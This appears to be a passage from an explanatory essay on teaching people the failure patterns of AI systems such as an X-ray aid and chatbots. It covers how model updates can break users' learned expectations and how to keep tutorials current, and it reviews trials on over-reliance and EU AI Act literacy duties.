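*Knowing About Knowing* also used both a tutorial and computed explanations. But its tutorial taught people about their own mistakes, so the study can't show whether lessons about a system's failures work better than explanations of its answers. *Explaining AI weaknesses improves human–AI performance in a dynamic control task* (Rieger, Schindler and colleagues, 2025) examined how explanations affect operators' understanding and behavior. Its result suggests that telling people about an AI's weaknesses helps, whether the information comes from a trainer or from the software.

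None of these experiments meets the requirements for a fair test. Alam and Mueller taught a system's limits but didn't measure reliance. Lai and colleagues measured accuracy but never included all four groups in one experiment. The mushroom-hunting experiment included all four groups, but it tested a single educational intervention in a virtual setting, so it can't show how well a cognitive tutorial would work for professionals on the job.

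### What separate studies can show

Lessons and explanations have not been compared in a fair test. The traffic light trial, where lessons raised accuracy by 5.4 points, can't be compared directly with Bansal's experiment, where explanations added nothing, because people in Bansal's comparison group already had a confidence score that pointed to most of the AI's errors. The tasks also left different amounts of room for improvement.

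Suppose lessons raise accuracy from 77% to 82% on a task where perfect use of the AI would give 95%. On another task, explanations raise it from 89% to 90%, and perfect use would give 93%. The lessons gain five points and the explanations gain one, but they achieve similar shares of the possible improvement, 5/18 (28%) for the lessons and 1/4 (25%) for the explanations.

Even if the tasks were identical, chance errors in both studies would make the comparison less certain. If each estimate has a standard error of 1.9 points, the standard error of their difference is

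√(1.9² + 1.9²) ≈ 2.7 points

The two effects would then have to differ by more than five points for chance to be an unlikely explanation, and few effects in this field are that large. Lai and colleagues were careful to compare their results with an earlier experiment on the same task only in general terms.

Separate studies show that explanations can reduce over-reliance, as they did in the large mazes, and that lessons sometimes fail. They also give a reason to expect little from explanations that don't help people check an answer. But they can't show that training is better in general, or by how much.

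### Teaching people to read explanations

A hospital can use more than one method. People had practiced with feedback before the maze paths helped them, and Lai's tutorials helped people who also saw highlights. But combining methods doesn't always help. In the traffic light trial, people who got lessons as well as advice with each photo did slightly worse than people who got only one of the two.

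Bansal's experiment suggests that practice with explanations is likely to fail when wrong answers have no reliable visible sign. People saw up to 50 explanations, with feedback after each one, but the highlights for a wrong answer could look just as reasonable as those for a right one. In the mazes, people could always see that an answer was wrong because the path crossed a wall.

Few real systems offer such a reliable sign, but a weaker one may be enough. Suppose the X-ray aid's heat map sometimes highlights the lettering at the edge of an image. In the hospital's log, this happens on 60 of the aid's 100 errors and on 45 of its 900 correct answers. The aid is therefore right on only 45 of the 105 images with this sign, or 43%. If doctors working alone are right on 80% of these images too, they should use their own judgment whenever the sign appears. They would then get about 84 of the 105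 right, 39 more than if they followed the aid.

Now suppose the sign also appears on 270 of the correct answers. The aid is then right on 270 of 330 such images, or 82%, so doctors should follow it despite the sign. Teaching them to distrust these heat maps would make their decisions slightly worse. For doctors who are right 80% of the time, the sign is worth acting on only if

correct answers with the sign < 4 × errors with the sign

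The hospital can count both in its log, and then on new images, before it writes the lesson.

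## Training for systems that change or take on any task

A lesson about a system's failures may be true only of the version its author studied. Suppose a new version of the X-ray aid is right on 90 of the hospital's 100 images of patients lying flat, up from 50, but on only 16 of the 40 images with pacemakers, down from 36. The two groups don't overlap, and its accuracy on all other images stays the same, so its overall accuracy rises from 90% to 92%.

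Doctors who took the tutorial still use their own judgment when a patient is lying flat and follow the label otherwise. With the old version, they made 930 correct decisions on the 1,000 images. With the new one, the results are:

| What the doctor does | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Follows the old tutorial | 910 |
| Always follows the aid | 920 |
| Follows the aid except on images with pacemakers | 936 |

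So the aid got better, the trained doctors got worse, and they would now do better to forget the tutorial.

### Updates that break users' expectations

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues tested this problem with a game in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019). Crowdworkers decided whether objects were defective, with advice from a simulated AI called Marvin. The right answers were random, so nobody could learn the task itself, but players could learn which objects Marvin got wrong, such as blue squares. Accepting right advice earned 4 cents and accepting wrong advice cost 16. Players could also press a button that always gave the right answer but earned nothing.

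Halfway through the 150 rounds, Marvin's accuracy rose from 80% to 85%. For some players, the update only removed errors, so Marvin might now fail only on small blue squares. These players did better than players whose Marvin never changed. For others, the update introduced errors on new kinds of objects, and they did worse than with no update because they had to learn Marvin's errors again.

The payments show how much was at stake. A player who knows the old errors perfectly earns 80 × 4 = 320 cents per 100 objects. In the worst case, all 15 of the new version's errors are on objects that the old version got right. A player who doesn't adapt then earns

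65 × 4 − 15 × 16 = 20 cents

Someone who knew the new errors perfectly would earn 340 cents, only 20 more than before the update. The researchers deliberately set a high penalty for mistakes. An update would do less damage in work where mistakes have milder consequences.

Bansal and colleagues measure how well an update preserves what users have learned with a compatibility score:

compatibility = cases both versions get right / cases the old version gets right

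They trained models to predict reoffending, loan defaults and deaths in hospital, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The later models performed better overall, but their compatibility scores were only 40% to 76%. Routine updates may well score higher, because they rarely involve 25 times as much data. Even a high score can be misleading. The X-ray aid's update scores 880/900, or 98%, but all 20 new errors are on images where the tutorial taught doctors to follow the aid.

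Developers can also train a new version to avoid new errors. Training normally minimizes a measure of error called the loss, and Bansal and colleagues add a penalty:

new loss = ordinary loss + λ × loss on cases the old version got right

A larger λ makes the update more compatible. Up to a point, this cost little accuracy in their tests.

### Keeping a tutorial up to date

A hospital could handle each new version of the X-ray aid in four steps, preferably before doctors start using it.

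1. Rerun the taught cases. The tutorial's author runs the new version on every image in the tutorial, and on a sample of images with known answers from each taught condition. Twenty images per condition can reveal a large change. If the aid were still right half the time on patients lying flat, it would have only a 2% chance of getting 15 or more of the 20 right.

2. Retire lessons that no longer hold. The aid is now right on 90% of images of patients lying flat and doctors alone on 80%, so the old rule should go. If the aid had improved only to 70%, the rule would still hold, but the tutorial would need the new figure.

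3. Look for new failures. The author lists the images that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong, then looks for a pattern and checks it on other images. Some of the test images should be new each time, in case the developers have trained the aid on the old ones.

4. Tell trained users what changed. Doctors will remember the old rule even after the author deletes it from the tutorial. A notice should state the old rule, say that it no longer applies, and give a case or two for the new one.

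If a vendor might change its system without notice, the author can rerun the cases every month. This depends on having a fixed task and cases with known answers.

### What people expect of language models

Someone might ask a chatbot to draft a contract and then to explain a blood test, and nobody can prepare test cases for everything its users will ask. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also describes the abilities of such systems as "jagged", because they do well on difficult benchmarks but still fail at some basic tasks. Users have to rely on the answers they have seen to guess what else a model can do.

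*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) studied these guesses. People estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such judgments, with questions from 79 benchmark tasks, and used them to train a small model that predicts how people's expectations change. They then compared its predictions with the actual answers of eight language models.

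Some natural inferences were wrong. For example, people who saw Llama-2 calculate an economic quantity correctly became more confident that it could solve a basic arithmetic problem, which it got wrong.

Vafa and colleagues scored each prediction as follows, where b is a person's confidence that the model will be right:

score = b if the model is right, and α × (1 − b) if it is wrong

The results are then scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A larger α suits situations where mistakes do more harm. With α = 1, GPT-4 had the best score of the eight models, 0.569. With α = 99, which corresponds to someone who uses a model only when at least 99% sure it will be right, GPT-4 had the worst score, 0.379. Vafa and colleagues conclude that more capable models can give people false confidence.

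However, the best score with α = 99 was only 0.392. At that setting, the score is almost the same as people's average doubt about the questions a model got wrong, so people were about 62% confident on the questions GPT-4 got wrong and 61% confident on those that Alpaca, a much weaker model, got wrong. People's overconfidence about all eight models seems more important than their slightly greater overconfidence about GPT-4. Regular users might do better, since these people saw only one answer from an unnamed model.

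Users can't yet rely on language models to warn them of likely failures. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) found that every model they tested was overconfident about its chances of success. Most models' predictions were better than chance, but newer and larger models generally weren't better at predicting which tasks they would fail.

### Trials of lessons about language models

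In the earlier trial with exam questions, lessons about GPT-3.5 didn't improve accuracy. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) followed up on this result in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, asking whether the model had no teachable failures, the software had described them badly, or accuracy was the wrong measure.

Stringham and colleagues judged a failure by its coverage (its share of all the model's errors) and its error ratio (wrong answers divided by right ones). With the old X-ray aid, patients lying flat accounted for 50 of the 100 errors, a coverage of 50%. The aid was wrong on 50 of these patients and right on 50, an error ratio of 1. They counted a failure as worth teaching if its error ratio was at least 0.5.

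GPT-3.5 did have such failures, but the software from the earlier trial described them rather poorly. The researchers then gave that trial's lessons to 20 people, mostly doctoral students who work on language technology and their friends. Before and after the lesson, participants said whether they would use the AI for each of the same 20 questions. Eighteen participants got better at anticipating when it would fail, and the average improvement was large (d = 0.88).

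The study had no control group, so some of the improvement may come from seeing the questions twice. The lesson also made people worse at anticipating failures on some topics. For questions about machine learning, their accuracy fell from 50% to 8%, apparently because they applied descriptions that didn't fit. People who know that an AI will fail on a question may still be unable to answer it themselves, so this result is compatible with the earlier one.

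General warnings have worked less well. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (2025), Puppart and Aru randomly assigned 36 Estonian high school students to read either a short introduction to ChatGPT or a longer text that also covered how it works, its limits and how to use it. The students then solved eight math puzzles with ChatGPT's advice, which was wrong on four.

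| | Short introduction | Text about limits |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted right advice | 81% | 63% |
| Accepted wrong advice | 56% | 49% |

The text significantly increased under-reliance but didn't significantly reduce over-reliance. It seems to have made students more suspicious without helping them tell right advice from wrong. Across both groups, students rejected wrong advice 69 times but then found the right answer in only 22 of those cases.

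TRR 318's *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI?* reports a similar result. Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau had people classify images with advice from an AI that got worse during the experiment. Urging people to be skeptical tended to make their results worse.

Practice may work better than a warning. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) gave French students aged 13 to 15 a two-hour workshop on how language models work and fail. The students practiced predicting whether a prompt would get a good answer, judging the answer, and revising the prompt or asking again. Two days later, they used a chatbot to solve six science problems unlike those they had practiced on. The researchers suggested a prompt for each problem, and three of the prompts left out important information.

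The 76 students from the workshop accepted 52% of the incomplete prompts, compared with 67% for 40 students who hadn't attended. When they accepted one, they asked a follow-up question 59% of the time, compared with 28% for the others. Their final answers scored only slightly higher, at 11.4 out of 20 compared with 10.3. The school assigned whole classes to the workshop according to their timetables, and 27 students who attended it missed the test, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

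### Are the lessons out of date on arrival?

One objection to teaching people a language model's failures is that developers will have replaced the model by the time someone has found the failures, written a lesson and tested it. The trials strongly support this objection. Stringham and colleagues published their study of GPT-3.5 long after much better models were available. On a set of 4,900 school math problems, they found five failures worth teaching, which covered 38% of GPT-3.5's errors. For the newer GPT-4o, they found one, which covered 11%. Puppart and Aru used puzzles meant for seventh and eighth graders, and a lesson that chatbots can't solve such puzzles would be wrong about current models.

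A lesson can be worth giving even if it doesn't stay true for long. Suppose a company spends 40 hours writing a lesson about one error, and 100 employees spend ten minutes each learning it. That takes 3,400 minutes in total. If each employee uses the chatbot five times a day, and the lesson prevents one 20-minute mistake in every 250 uses, it saves 40 minutes a day and makes up the time spent on it after 85 working days, or about four months. The model may well have changed by then. If the company could write the lesson in four hours, it would make up the time after 31 working days. For a general chatbot, then, lessons about particular errors make sense mainly when they are quick to write and the errors are common or serious.

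### Lessons that might last longer

A lesson can also teach people how to check answers, or which kinds of task to be careful with. Each sort of lesson can go out of date for a different reason:

| Lesson | Example | What would make it out of date |
|---|---|---|
| A particular error | "It gets this tax rule wrong" | An update that fixes the error |
| Checking | "Open the source and look for the claim" | Errors that the check no longer catches |
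| Kinds of task | "Don't rely on it alone to decide whether chest pain is serious" | A much lower error rate, or an easier way to check |

Some evidence supports teaching users to check a system's answers. Clerc's students applied what they had learned to new tasks, and Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, found signs that a lesson could teach users to look for. In their experiment with 308 people, explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, but people relied less on wrong answers that came with sources or inconsistent explanations.

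*Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically*, by Ayre, Taba and colleagues, reports a randomized trial of lessons about kinds of task. Australian adults without a university education saw an animation or a set of images about asking ChatGPT health questions. Both made people less inclined to ask it higher-risk questions and had no effect on lower-risk ones. This effect was more selective than the general suspicion among Puppart and Aru's students, but the trial measured intentions, not behaviour.

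Such lessons probably last longer, because they depend less on the details of one model. But none of these trials tested people again after an update, and the workshop students waited only two days, so there is no direct evidence of this. A good test would teach one group about particular errors and another about checking, then test both several months later on the old and new versions of the model.

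Even good checking habits may need revising when a system's error rate changes. In the earlier example of the analyst's false alarms, a check was worth up to three minutes at an error rate of 10%, but it would be worth at most 18 seconds if the rate fell to 1%.

Lessons about how a model works can go out of date too. In *Turning Language Model Training from Black Box into a Sandbox* (2026), students trained small language models, and mentions of misconceptions in their explanations of models' errors fell from 37 to 10. One misconception was that the model "searches the web", but many chatbots now do.

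### Who pays for and maintains the training

Developers know when a new version is coming and have their own test results. The organization that uses the system knows its users' tasks and can measure how well users do them without the system. It would make sense for developers to publish known failures and changes with each version, and for the organization to maintain the tutorial. Hospitals with the same X-ray aid could share the cost of test images and lessons. However, developers may have little commercial reason to publish this information.

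Article 4 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, originally required both developers and organizations that use AI to ensure that their staff had enough "AI literacy". *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July 27, 2026, weakened this duty, partly because of the burden on smaller companies. Developers and organizations must now take measures to "support the development" of AI literacy, but don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. The European Commission and member states must help, and the Commission must publish practical examples. Public support will probably pay for general courses more often than for a tutorial on one hospital's X-ray aid.

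The Act sets stricter rules for high-risk systems. Under Articles 13 and 14, developers must supply instructions that cover a system's limitations and enable the people who oversee it to understand those limitations and stay alert to over-reliance. Article 26 requires organizations that use the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence and training. The 2026 regulation postponed these three articles without changing their text. They will apply from December 2, 2027 to listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

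The regulation also added a duty that could help tutorial authors. If another company turns an AI system into a high-risk one, the original developer must tell that company about known limitations and "failure modes", but doesn't have to tell the users. The duty doesn't apply if the developer had clearly ruled out such a change.

A hospital could probably satisfy Article 4 with a general course on AI. But once the stricter rules apply, the doctors who oversee its X-ray aid will need to understand the limits of that aid, which an update can suddenly change.
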